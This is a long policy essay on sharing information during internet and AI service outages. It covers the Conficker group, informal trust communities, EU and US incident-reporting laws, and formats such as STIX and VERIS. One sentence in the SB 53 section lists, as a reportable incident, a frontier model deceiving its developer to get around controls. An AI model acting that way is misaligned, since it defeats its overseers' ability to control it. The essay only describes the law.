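On 28 January 2009 the Shadowserver Foundation, a security group, set up a mailing list whose members nearly all knew each other already. Around then, T.J. Campana of Microsoft asked Rodney Joffe of Neustar, the company that ran .biz, for help blocking addresses. Joffe asked ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, to waive its registration fees. ICANN had never received such a request, but it agreed. A few days later many of these people attended a conference in Atlanta that had been planned before the Conficker worm became urgent, and those who met there became the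 group's core.

The group eventually had 30 listed members, including Microsoft, Cisco, Facebook, several domain registries and most of the big antivirus companies, which were direct rivals. Georgia Tech stored the data from infected machines because the companies regarded a university as neutral. By 12 February the group had registered every address that Conficker would try over the next ten days.

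The author then released a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, under 116 endings, most of which belonged to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to prepare. ICANN approached more than 100 national registries through whatever contacts it could find. Some said they needed a court order to block an address that already had an owner, and one took the request as a threat, but the vast majority helped. On 1 April the group blocked all the addresses and nothing happened. A week later the author sent out an update that blocking addresses could not stop, because it used a feature that let infected machines pass files directly to one another.

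The group also made mistakes. In March it failed to register two addresses (three, according to another passage in the history), and the author used the gap to upgrade more machines. Even so, nearly everyone interviewed thought the group had succeeded in its main aim of keeping the author from controlling the infected computers, although they were judging their own work and nobody knows what the author intended to do. They were much more critical of the cleanup of infected machines, which some called an "absolute failure". At least five million computers were still infected, and cleaning them required help from internet providers and owners all over the world, most of whom nobody in the group knew.

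Relations with the US government were poor. Members passed warnings to officials through friends, and the government's computer emergency team joined the list only in mid-March. Most of those who commented said information flowed only one way. Officials also presented the group's research in classified briefings without naming its source. This annoyed the researchers, and it meant someone could hear a finding repeated and mistake it for independent confirmation. The government did help indirectly by funding SRI, a research institute whose analysis of the worm was important. Chinese authorities quickly agreed to block addresses under .cn, though the group had expected them to be difficult. Sharing data with them caused conflict later.

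The group's other weakness was funding. ICANN's waiver removed the fees, but the labor was largely unpaid, and many members worked nights and weekends. Several cited burnout. Some thought two or three paid staff could have caught the errors in March, while others thought errors would have happened anyway. Some national registries later said they would stop blocking addresses for the newer version, partly because of the cost. One member believed Zeus, another family of malware, had grown so large because "we were all working on Conficker".

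### Why personal trust is fast and scales badly

Ashwin Mathew and Coye Cheshire, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have studied the social side of network operations since at least 2010, when they wrote *The New Cartographers*. In *Risky Business*, they examine stolen internet addresses, spam and forged answers from the domain name system. They argue that technical safeguards are not enough to deal with any of these problems, because security also depends on engineers trusting one another. Mathew's later fieldwork and survey, summarized in *Trust, Cooperation, and Learning in Information Security*, found that the more sensitive the information, the more likely people are to share it only within a small group whose members all know each other.

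Operators can often warn each other faster through informal contacts than through formal channels. Suppose an engineer at a cloud company suspects at three in the morning that a bad update is about to spread. A formal warning may have to go through a manager, a lawyer and a customer's support desk, while calling a friend who works for the customer takes a minute. The friend knows from experience how often the engineer is right, and can be trusted not to post the guess online.

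That experience takes time to acquire. One of Mathew's interviewees described repeated interactions over a number of years. A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to know each other. The core of the Conficker group had about a dozen people, or 66 pairs. By late March, the group's main list had at least 300 people, or at least 44,850 pairs. Vouching removes the need for everyone to know each other, because a newcomer has to know only two members, but the other members then have to rely on those two members' judgment.

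The risk of a leak also grows with the size of the group. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking something in a given year (a guess for illustration), a group of 12 has an 89% chance of getting through the year without a leak, and a group of 300 has a 5% chance. Members of the Conficker group worried that the worm's author was reading their main list.

To manage its growth, the Conficker group split into subgroups for tasks such as analyzing the worm and registering addresses. Nearly everyone interviewed approved of this, but the subgroups did not always talk to each other, and even some leaders lost track of the overall effort. Mathew describes the entire security field similarly, as tightly closed groups with few links between them. This is a serious limitation in an outage that crosses several industries, because the people who each have part of the necessary information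 may not share a group.

Communities of engineers can sometimes bring about large-scale change. *Peer(ing) pressure* (2025) describes a campaign that made real progress on a security problem that had troubled network engineers for more than thirty years. But a campaign can take years to win people over, which is too slow to help during an outage that may last only an hour.

### Exclusion, fragility and accountability

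Newcomers have long complained about these groups. In a 2010 exchange about NSP-SEC, William Pitcock objected that someone new to the field could hardly ever meet the "trusted people" whose approval they needed, and Gadi Evron, a co-founder of the outages list, answered that getting connected and trusted was simply a process (Evron (2010), *NSP-SEC*). Solar Designer, who ran a security list for makers of the Linux operating system, was more troubled by the problem than Evron. In *Vouching system* (2011), he feared that vouching would produce an elite club, though he still thought it would be better than copying people in on emails case by case.

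Barry Greene, a longtime organizer of NSP-SEC, advised newcomers in 2025 who wanted to join these communities to apply to a network security group at FIRST, or to attend NANOG's security sessions and talk to the speakers. That is reasonable advice for someone whose employer will pay for the trip, but less useful to an engineer at a small provider in a poor country, and Mathew recommends paying for travel, supporting local meetups and setting up mentoring. Exclusion can also hurt insiders. In March 2009, ICANN had to improvise its approach to the national registries partly because it had no dedicated security contact at each of them.

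These groups also depend on a few people who may leave. When NSP-SEC closed, Greene explained that many of its members were retiring and nobody had time to run it (quoted in Weaver, 2025, *New c-nsp, j-nsp, a-nsp, etc mailing lists*). The outages list nearly closed that spring too. Jared Mauch's server, which hosted the list, failed, and he had to restore a backup from 2023 (Mauch, 2025, *outages list badly broken, flooding messages*). In the same discussion, McGurrin (2025) reported receiving 77 copies of a single message. New people could not subscribe, and during a Zoom outage that April, alerts went to an address that one member had removed long before. The list reopened in May at Packet Clearing House, a nonprofit, with donated time and resources (rode, 2025, *We're Back! Outages mailing is now open!*).

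Defenders can fairly reply that informal groups are easy to replace. Greene noted that several others had grown out of NSP-SEC, and that most of its veterans had moved to better tools. But members of the old group find the new ones through friends, and outsiders may not know they exist.

Accountability is harder to defend. The Conficker group took down websites without any regulator's approval. In its history of the effort, the Rendon Group acknowledges that some people might question the Conficker group's authority, but argues that the takedowns were essential and that the group quickly restored the few legitimate sites it had shut by mistake. That is a decent record, but the sites' owners had to rely on the goodwill of the people who had taken them down. An engineer expelled from a trust community is in the same position. This seems tolerable for a few weeks in an emergency, but less so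 for an effort that lasts years, as the Conficker group's did.

### What an on-call list for AI services would need

The companies that run AI models have no well-known equivalent of NSP-SEC. A private one may exist, since such groups often hide their membership, as NSP-SEC did. Engineers can reach their own suppliers. For example, OpenAI's staff got their cloud provider to lift its attack defenses on 23 July 2026. But OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, and neither is an obvious company to call when the other's service fails.

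An on-call contact list would be a modest start. It could cover model providers, the cloud companies that rent out GPUs (the chips that run most large AI models) and inference operators, which run models for other businesses. NSP-SEC's application form would serve as a template for each entry. An AI version should also list the sites and regions each person is responsible for and what they can do without approval, such as moving traffic or lifting a filter.

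Engineers at different companies may find it harder to get permission to talk than to exchange phone numbers. Contracts often forbid them to discuss a supplier, so each company's lawyers would have to approve a few questions in advance, such as when the errors started, whether traffic rose before or after them, which regions are affected, and whether the fault seems to be the company's own or a supplier's. If OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI had exchanged answers on 3 September 2026, they could have learned within minutes whether their outages were likely to be connected. The questions should leave out prices and business plans, which antitrust law makes risky for competitors to discuss.

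People vouch for individuals, but the engineer on duty changes from week to week. So each company could name three people whom the others have met, and provide one phone number that always reaches one of them. Ten companies would make a group of 30, small enough for everyone to get to know each other at a couple of meetings a year. The list should be open to reports of any serious failure, whether or not it looks like an attack.

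Such a community would also have to work while its members' services are down. Its alert system should run on equipment that no member operates or depends on, with ordinary phone calls as a fallback. The 12 organizations that run the root servers, at the top of the domain name system, have a routine worth copying. According to the Root Server Operators' *July 2025 Meeting Report* (2025), they announced staff changes and then ran a scheduled test of their alert system, which sends text messages, voice calls and emails, and everyone received the alert by at least one of these. Someone has to organize such tests and update outdated phone numbers, and it would be wise to pay that person from the beginning.

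## Reporting an outage to authorities and getting warnings back

Engineers in informal groups choose what to tell one another, but banks, cloud companies and other regulated firms must by law report some failures. Authorities can compare these reports, even when the firms involved might never talk to each other. The reporting duties cover AI outages unevenly. A bank that loses an AI service for a few hours may have to report it the same day, while the company whose model failed may not have to report anything.

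Take an invented bank in the EU that uses an outside AI model to screen payments for fraud and sanctions violations before releasing them. At 09:00 on a Tuesday the model stops answering, and it comes back at 15:00. The bank's staff notice at 09:10. The bank normally handles 200,000 payments a day, and about 70,000 get stuck. (This is a realistic length, close to that of Microsoft's outage in Sweden in September 2026.)

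### Deciding whether the outage is reportable

Banks in the EU follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on technology risks in finance that has applied since January 2025. It covers accidents as well as attacks, and a supplier's failure counts if it disrupts the bank's own services. But banks have to report only major incidents. An incident is major if it affects a critical service, such as payments, and also meets at least two of six thresholds. (A successful break-in that could lead to data loss needs no second threshold.)

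| Criterion | Threshold | The invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and transactions | More than 10% of the service's customers, more than 100,000 customers, or more than 10% of daily transactions, among other tests | Met: 35% of the day's payments |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime in a system that supports a critical function | Met: 6 hours |
| Reputation | Press coverage, repeated complaints, a breach of regulatory requirements or a likely loss of customers | Possibly met |
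| Geography | Effects in at least two EU countries | Not met if all its customers are in one country |
| Data | Damage to data that hurts the business or its compliance with the rules | Probably not met |
| Cost | More than €100,000 | Unknown on the day |

If payments arrive at a steady pace, the outage will have affected 10% of the bank's daily total by about 10:45 and lasted two hours by 11:00. It therefore counts as a major incident by 11:00, whether or not anyone knows the cause.

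If the bank had switched to a backup model after half an hour, it would have met neither threshold, and the supervisor would probably not have heard about the first model's failure. That is reasonable for finding banks in trouble, but less helpful for finding weak suppliers, because failures that the best-prepared customers handle well are not counted.

A shared failure can also stay below the reporting thresholds at every affected firm. Suppose a model fails for 90 minutes and delays payments for 60,000 customers at each of 20 banks, affecting 7% of each bank's customers and payments. The failure affects 1.2 million customers in total, but no bank has crossed the limits for customers, transactions or downtime. Unless a bank meets two of the other criteria, it doesn't have to report the failure. DORA requires most firms to add up smaller incidents that have the same apparent cause and happen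 at least twice in six months, but each firm adds up only its own incidents.

### Who gets the report, when and with what in it

The bank reports to its national financial supervisor, which forwards the report to the European Central Bank (ECB) if the bank is large enough for the ECB to supervise directly. The first report is due within four hours of the bank classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the bank noticed the problem. Suppose the bank classifies the incident as major at 11:15 and reports at the deadline.

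1. By 15:15 on Tuesday it sends an initial notification. This says when the bank detected the incident, what happened, which thresholds it met, whether the fault came from a supplier and whether the bank has activated its backup plans.
2. By 15:15 on Friday, 72 hours later, it sends an intermediate report with the number of customers and payments involved, the time of recovery and the measures taken so far.
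3. Within a month of the intermediate report, or of its latest update, it sends a final report with the root cause, the permanent fix and the costs.

The bank must also tell its customers without undue delay if the incident affects their financial interests, as a late salary payment would.

These deadlines are short for regulation, but the first still falls 15 minutes after the model has come back. The bank can also report only what it knows. If the model had gone down because a cloud region failed, as in July 2026, the bank could name the model provider but perhaps not the cloud company. The final report a month later may name the cloud company, if the supplier has explained the cause by then.

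### What the companies behind the model have to report

The companies whose systems actually failed fall under other laws, and several of these would not apply to our outage.

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, covers cloud companies and data centers along with energy, transport, health and other sectors. Banks report under DORA instead. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours of noticing a significant incident, even an accidental one, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. For cloud companies, EU rules say a significant incident includes a service being completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or having limited availability for more than an hour for over 5% of its EU users or over a million of them, whichever is fewer. A six-hour failure at a large cloud provider could easily qualify. The definition of a cloud provider is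 broad and may also cover a company that only runs AI models, but this is less certain.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this duty's triggers with those of other laws. A "serious incident" is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider has two days to report an infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the rest.

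Our outage fails this test for two reasons. A six-hour disruption is hardly irreversible, and payment screening is probably not a high-risk use. The act treats software that judges a person's creditworthiness as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026), but it exempts software that detects financial fraud. If the same model had also scored loan applications, its failure would have involved a high-risk system, but the provider would still have had to report it only if serious harm followed.

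In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Since Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, it presumably has little practical effect until those dates. The law also changes who receives some of the reports. The European Commission's AI Office will supervise systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), will receive serious incident reports.

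Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have also had to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. "Serious incident" has the same meaning here, so an outage in which a model simply stops answering would normally not count.

California's SB 53 is narrower still, and an outage doesn't fit any of the incidents it covers. Developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) must report four kinds of "critical safety incident": tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that results in death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. They have 15 days to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of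 death or serious injury. SB 53 is broader than the AI Act in one respect, because the fourth kind of incident requires no actual harm.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, now uses California's definition. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version depended on at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. When the governor signed the act in December 2025, her office said the reporting deadline was 72 hours.

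Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its reporting requirement has not started because the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must first issue a detailed rule. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Once the rule takes effect, covered organizations will have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Until then, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

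Even then, CIRCIA would probably not cover an accidental outage. The statute defines a cyber incident as something that jeopardizes information or systems "without lawful authority", which describes an intruder much better than an engineer whose authorized repair goes wrong. A 2022 rule from US bank regulators is broader. It requires banks to report serious computer failures, including accidental ones, within 36 hours, and requires their service providers to warn them about disruptions likely to last four hours or more.

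| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Does a six-hour accidental outage count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | EU financial firms | Major incident, whatever the cause | 4 hours after classification and at most 24 after noticing; further reports at 72 hours and a month | Yes, for our bank |
| NIS2 | Cloud companies, data centers and many other sectors | Significant incident, whatever the cause | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month | Probably, for a large cloud provider |
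| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI | Death or another listed harm | 2, 10 or 15 days | No |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Four kinds of safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | No |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | US critical infrastructure | Qualifying cyber incident | 72 hours; 24 for ransom payments | Probably not |

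Lawmakers wrote the AI laws to address dangerous behavior, and they had good reasons not to flood regulators with reports of minor problems like slow chatbots. As a result, authorities learn about AI outages mainly from cloud companies and banks, and hardly at all from the companies that run the models. They may never hear about an AI outage that hits schools or law firms.

### Too many reports about one incident

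Companies complain that they have to report the same event several times. If our bank's outage had also exposed customers' data, the bank would have had to send a second report to the data protection authority within 72 hours. In the US, a single cyber incident at an electricity or water company can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), an account by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber of a panel held by Congress's audit office. Repeated reporting matters most in the first hours, because the people filling in the forms often need answers from the people doing the repairs.

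Officials reply that they are already fixing this. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA's final rule to existing requirements. CIRCIA also lets a company skip the report to CISA if it has sent substantially similar information to another agency that has agreed to share it. How much this helps will depend on how many agencies sign such agreements, which nobody can judge until the rule is out.

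The EU has reduced some duplicate reporting. DORA replaced the separate incident reports that banks used to file under payments law, and banks that report under DORA don't have to file a second report under NIS2. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single EU entry point through which a company could meet its reporting duties under several laws at once. The proposal is part of a second, broader Digital Omnibus, which is not yet law.

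EU governments agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 that rejects the single entry point. They want an entry point in each country and more uniform notification rules, according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position, and negotiations between the two can start only after it does. For now, companies still use separate channels.

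National entry points would work well enough for our bank, since it operates in one country. They would be less useful to a cloud company with customers in all 27 EU countries, or to anyone trying to reconstruct a failure that crosses borders.

When a bank and its cloud provider each report the same failure, both reports are useful because they describe different layers of it. An authority that has both can connect the stuck payments to the broken equipment. Two reports from the same bank to two agencies mostly waste time, so a sensible system would have each company report once and the authorities share the reports with each other.

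### How warnings come back

After our bank reports an incident, its national supervisor must share the details with the European Banking Authority, the ECB and the country's cybersecurity authorities, among others. The European bodies then assess whether the incident matters to other countries. If it does, they notify the supervisors there, who can warn their own banks.

Combining reports at the European level makes a shared cause much easier to spot. Suppose 20 banks use the failed model, two in each of ten countries, and each independently has a 30% chance (a guess for illustration) of crossing the reporting thresholds. The chance that both banks in a given country report is 0.3², or 9%, so the chance that no national supervisor receives two reports is 0.91¹⁰, or about 39%. Someone who could see the reports from all ten countries would have at least two 99% of the time.

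The EU also has a systemic cyber incident coordination framework (EU-SCICF) for failures that could threaten the whole financial system. The European Systemic Risk Board recommended it in December 2021 because it worried that authorities in different countries would respond to the same incident without coordinating, and might make matters worse. In July 2024, the EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets announced that they would set it up. The framework has a secretariat, a forum where authorities test and improve the arrangements, and a crisis coordination function that connects them during an emergency.

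EU-SCICF is meant to help authorities agree on what has failed and avoid contradictory decisions, such as one country telling banks to disconnect from a supplier while another tells them to wait. Banks are not members, so they rely on their own supervisors to pass information on.

The UK involves firms more directly. When an incident threatens major disruption, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority coordinate through the Authorities' Response Framework. The Cross Market Business Continuity Group also brings together senior people from banks and market operators during the incident, so that firms can compare observations and hear from the authorities at the same time.

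UK regulators also have rules for critical third parties, suppliers that authorities supervise directly because so many financial firms depend on them. A supplier designated by the Treasury must report serious incidents to the firms it serves as well as to the regulators. This seems a better design for outages, because firms hear directly from the company that knows most about the incident. But it covers only designated suppliers, and an AI company may become important to banks well before the Treasury designates it.

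All of these arrangements are slow, which limits their usefulness. Our bank's notification could arrive after the model had recovered, and the supervisor would still have to read it, pass it on and wait for others. For an outage of a few hours, a bank would learn more from a status page or a phone call. Official warnings are more useful when a failure lasts for days, or when other firms could still make the same mistake.

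### Does information flow only one way?

Firms have long complained that they report to the government and hear little back, as members of the Conficker group did. The same complaint could arise under DORA, because a supervisor must acknowledge a report but has to offer feedback, such as anonymized information about similar threats, only where feasible. The European supervisory authorities also publish yearly summaries of major incidents, which may help a bank plan but come much too late to help it respond. Authorities have slightly stronger duties under NIS2. They should reply within 24 hours of the early warning where possible, with initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice on limiting the damage.

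Authorities have some fair reasons for not sharing reports immediately and in full. First reports are often wrong, so it makes sense for a supervisor to check them before repeating them. Reports also contain confidential details about named firms, and companies would write less frankly if they expected competitors to read them.

CISA argues that firms benefit from incident reports they never see. In November 2026 it introduced a more detailed form, saying that better data would help it link seemingly unrelated incidents and warn likely targets. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said that "one organization's detection is another's protection". This is plausible for attacks, where CISA can pass on threat indicators. The benefit is smaller for outages, because the new questions cover malware, social engineering, hacking and insider threats, and a botched software update fits none of these.

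Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold names and unconfirmed causes, but not to withhold a warning altogether. A supervisor with outage reports from six banks could warn the others without naming a bank or guessing at the cause: "Several firms have lost access to the same AI screening service since 09:00; check your backups."

### The review of 24 countries

Few countries seem to have set up this kind of exchange for AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries on 22 measures of readiness for AI risks, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Only six had "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and seven had them for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises.

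By contrast, 16 of the 24 had stable arrangements for detecting and monitoring risks, and 14 took part in international work on standards and evaluation. About 40% had stable arrangements for responding to, recovering from and learning from incidents. Many governments are therefore set up to monitor AI problems and discuss them with other countries, but have no routine for reporting failures.

These figures are a rough guide. The review covers AI risks of every kind, so a country could score well without any plan for an outage. Because the reviewers relied on public documents, a country could also score badly even if its financial supervisors exchange warnings in private. Incident reporting and near misses share one score, which makes it hard to score a country that has a good system for reporting incidents but none for near misses. The reviewers caution against reading the results as a ranking.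 Still, the low scores for reporting are consistent with the laws, since most of the duties described above are new, postponed or aimed at something other than outages.

### What a joint outage registry would add

Authorities could go further and keep a joint outage registry, in which suppliers, customers and regulators file reports of the same failure under one entry. An analyst could then see that 40 banks' stuck payments, three model providers' errors and one cloud region's lost connection were part of a single event. Existing registries of AI outages, such as the one Wu built, rely largely on what providers choose to publish, so they have the same delays and omissions.

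The people running a registry would have to decide what counts as one outage. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems: when one model fails across many separate deployments, should that count as one incident or many? For outages, it would make sense to record both, with one entry for the cause and a linked entry for each organization affected. (The details of such records are a subject of their own.)

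A registry could also show whether AI services are becoming less reliable or just more popular. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a count of incidents mixes together how risky a technology is, how much people use it and how likely they are to report a problem. The paper studies self-driving cars because California requires companies to report collisions and publishes the miles driven, so a rate can be calculated. It compares this data with a public database that relies on press reports, which had 75 self-driving incidents over more than ten years, recorded an average of 170 days late. To calculate a rate for outages, a registry would need to collect the number of requests each service handles, which AI companies may regard as a trade secret.

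Telecommunications has a working model for reporting outages. In 2004 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set a reporting threshold of 900,000 user-minutes for outages lasting at least 30 minutes. User-minutes are the number of users affected multiplied by the length of the outage in minutes, so an outage that cut off 30,000 people for half an hour would just reach the threshold. Under a similar rule, the supplier would have had to report the imagined 90-minute failure at 20 banks, which no bank had to report. That failure affected 1.2 million users, for a total of 108 million user-minutes, or 120 times the threshold.

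The FCC keeps individual reports confidential, partly so that attackers cannot use them to find weak points. Outsiders therefore learn less, which is why engineers started the public outages list. An AI registry would face the same trade-off. Promptly releasing summaries that name the supplier but not its customers might be a reasonable compromise.

DORA comes closest to an official proposal. It required the European supervisory authorities to study a single EU hub for major incident reports from financial firms. Their assessment, published in January 2025, compared a central hub with closer data sharing and with the existing system. The World Internet Conference wants governments and companies to connect incident reporting to emergency response across platforms and borders, building on a common reporting framework from the OECD. Georgetown University researchers cited by Sidhu and colleagues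 argue for mandatory reporting of all AI incidents and near misses.

None of these proposals is quite a registry of AI outages. The EU hub would cover only finance, and the other two are mainly about AI systems that cause harm. A modest registry would not need a new institution. NIS2 authorities already receive reports from cloud companies, and financial supervisors receive them from banks. They could start by matching the two sets of reports by time and supplier, and by asking the large model providers to report their own outages voluntarily.

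## Writing incident records that others can use

Whether a computer can match different companies' reports of the same outage depends on how people wrote them. After the Azure outage of 23 July 2026, Microsoft called the region "West US" in its review, MongoDB called it "westus" in its notice, and OpenAI did not name the provider in its write-up. A careful reader can still connect the three reports, but a program that looks for identical entries will not match them.

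Language models can help extract facts from incident reports, but they make mistakes. Chu and colleagues labeled 460 of their public cloud reports by hand and tested how accurately six models extracted the same facts. The highest average accuracy for each cloud was 95% for AWS, 81% for Azure and 77% for Google Cloud. For the start times of Google's incidents, the best model was right only 65% of the time. If errors are independent, a program comparing two such reports would have both start times right in only 42% of cases. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would surely do better. But no model can extract a fact that the writer left out, such as the name of OpenAI's provider.

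The alternative is a structured record, in which each fact has its own labeled field and, where possible, a fixed list of answers. Firms then have to agree on the fields and on how to send the records.

### STIX and TAXII

Cybersecurity has had such agreements for years. The standards organization OASIS publishes a format called Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) and TAXII, a companion method for sending records.

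A STIX record is a network of objects and the relationships between them. An object can be an attacker, a piece of malware, an organization, a location or a threat indicator. A relationship is a separate record that links two objects, for example "this indicator indicates that malware". One firm can therefore publish a description of malware, and another can later link a new indicator to it without rewriting the description.

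STIX also has lists of standard terms, so that one firm doesn't write "Energy" where another writes "Energy Sector" (OASIS, *STIX v2.1*, 2025). Some lists are closed, but firms may add their own terms to others, which makes the format more flexible and the records harder to compare.

Each object has an identifier. For technical items such as internet addresses, STIX recommends calculating the identifier from the item itself, so two firms will independently produce the same identifier for the same address. It recommends random identifiers for organizations, places and incidents. Two firms that describe the same data center will therefore normally give it different identifiers, which makes outages harder to match.

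STIX was slow to cover incidents. By 2020 some users had built their own incident objects, and the editors proposed adding an official "stub", a nearly empty object for people to extend. In *Adding an Incident SDO stub to 2.1*, Mates expected that agreeing on the contents would be a challenge and worried that a stub that everyone filled in differently "may do us more harm than good". Patrick liked an outline that Mates had drawn up but could not see in the example how to record where something had happened. The committee adopted the stub.

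A draft extension, OASIS's *Incident Extension Suite* (2024), adds most of what an outage record needs. It covers events that involve no attacker, such as an administrator's mistake. Firms can record a loss of availability with a severity from 0 to 100, start and end times, and how precise those times are. They can link it to a location and to the equipment involved. They can also link an event to the task that caused it, "usually due to an error", which fits Microsoft's botched repair. Firms can therefore use STIX to share records of accidental outages, but only if their software supports the extension.

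TAXII is simpler. A server holds collections of records, and each firm's software sends web requests to add records to a collection or fetch those that other firms have added. OASIS's *TAXII Version 2.1* (2021) lets a client request everything added after a given time, normally the time of its last visit. The server filters by when each record arrived, so a report filed weeks after an outage still shows up as new. A server can keep separate collections for separate trust groups, each of which decides who gets access, and can leave out records that a particular client may not see.

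The 2021 version reserves a place for channels, which would push new records to subscribers, but does not define them. Clients therefore have to check repeatedly for new records. A client that checks every five minutes will receive a record two and a half minutes late on average, which is fine for most purposes.

### One indicator, from sender to recipient

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, built a national exchange called Automated Indicator Sharing on these standards. Suppose a credit union finds that malware on one of its computers is sending passwords to the address 203.0.113.7.

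1. The credit union's software writes an indicator. It contains a pattern to search for (traffic to that address), the date from which the pattern is valid and a Traffic Light Protocol label.
2. The software identifies itself to CISA's TAXII server with a digital certificate and posts the indicator. A firm without such software can fill in a web form.
3. CISA's system checks the format and looks for personal information unrelated to the threat. Staff review anything that the system cannot clear automatically.
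4. CISA removes the credit union's name, unless the credit union has agreed to let others see it.
5. CISA publishes the indicator to the other participants, sometimes with an assessment of how well other evidence supports it.
6. A hospital's software asks the server for anything new, receives the indicator and adds the address to the list that its firewall blocks.

The hospital is now protected, though no one there knows what happened at the credit union. But its staff cannot judge the warning by the sender's reputation, as members of a trust community could. If the address belongs to a company that hosts many websites, blocking it may also cut off harmless ones. A cautious hospital would set its software to raise an alarm and let a person decide whether to block the address.

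This works because an internet address means the same thing everywhere. But to use a warning like "the model timed out", the recipient has to know which model, where it was running and when the timeouts began. The exchange is also meant for threat indicators and defensive measures, so a firm with an accidental outage would have nothing suitable to submit.

### Formats closer to outages and AI

Several other formats are better suited to accidents, to AI or occasionally to both.

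The Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS) came out of Verizon's yearly study of data breaches. It describes an incident by who acted, what they did, which assets they affected and whether confidentiality, integrity or availability suffered. Its actions include errors and environmental hazards, so it can record a bad update or a flood. It can describe an outside partner by industry and country, which is useful for statistics but doesn't show whether two firms share a supplier.

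The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) in 2025. FIRE covers operational failures as well as attacks. It gives authorities in different countries a common set of items to request, so that a bank working in five countries doesn't have to describe the same failure in five ways. A bank whose payments were delayed by a failed AI model could use FIRE to report the incident, but the format has no dedicated place to describe the model.

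The OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents, which Sidhu and colleagues compare with other AI reporting forms, has 29 criteria. The criteria cover whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, with categories such as overreliance, misuse and human error, and whether several systems interacted. The framework is mostly about harm, including details such as whether the incident affected children or trade unions.

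The AI Incident Database is a public collection of press and other reports, grouped into one entry per incident. Each entry lists the alleged developer, deployer and victims. The database's editors host several classification schemes because they think reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database.

Sidhu and colleagues also propose their own template. The reporter must give the model's name and version, the suspected contributing factors, and dates for the start, detection and end of the incident, each marked as known, estimated or unknown. Of the AI forms here, only this one seems usable for an outage, though it would need some changes. Its list of harms has no entry for loss of service, so an outage would have to go under financial harm or "other". The dates also don't include times, and most AI outages start and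 end on the same day.

| Format | Cause | Duration | Model version | Upstream supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STIX with the 2024 draft | Linked events and tasks | Start and end, with stated precision | Possible, as a software version | Linked organization and equipment |
| VERIS | Categories, including error | Yes | No field | Partner's industry and country |
| FIRE | Yes | Yes | No field | Yes |
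| OECD framework | Detailed categories | Dates | Less emphasis than on how the system was used | Indirectly, through interacting systems |
| AI Incident Database | Optional classification | One date | No field | Alleged developer and deployer |
| Template by Sidhu and colleagues | Required, as suspected factors | Required, as dates | Required | Free text only |

The formats that handle suppliers well come from security and finance, and the one that requires a model version comes from AI research. A firm could combine them without much trouble. None of them includes an agreed list of the facilities where AI models run, and that would be harder to supply.

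### Two records of the same failure

An invented example shows why such a list matters. Harbor is an inference host, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. At 14:00 UTC, a power fault stops the machines in one of its buildings. A clinic that buys directly from Harbor loses the model that sorts its patients' messages. A law firm loses its contract search, which it buys from Tern, a reseller that rents machines from Harbor. The law firm has never heard of Harbor. Both customers send a record to an exchange they trust.

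| Field | Clinic | Law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 14:01 UTC, known | 14:05 UTC, estimated |
| Detection | 14:03 UTC | 14:19 UTC |
| Service | Message sorting | Contract search |
| Model and version | Alder 3.1 | Birch, version unknown |
| Region | US West | Oregon |
| Upstream provider | Harbor | Tern |
| Facility | HB-0417 | HB-0417 |
| Error type | Server error | Timeout |
| Suspected cause and confidence | Fault at the host, medium | Tern overloaded, low |
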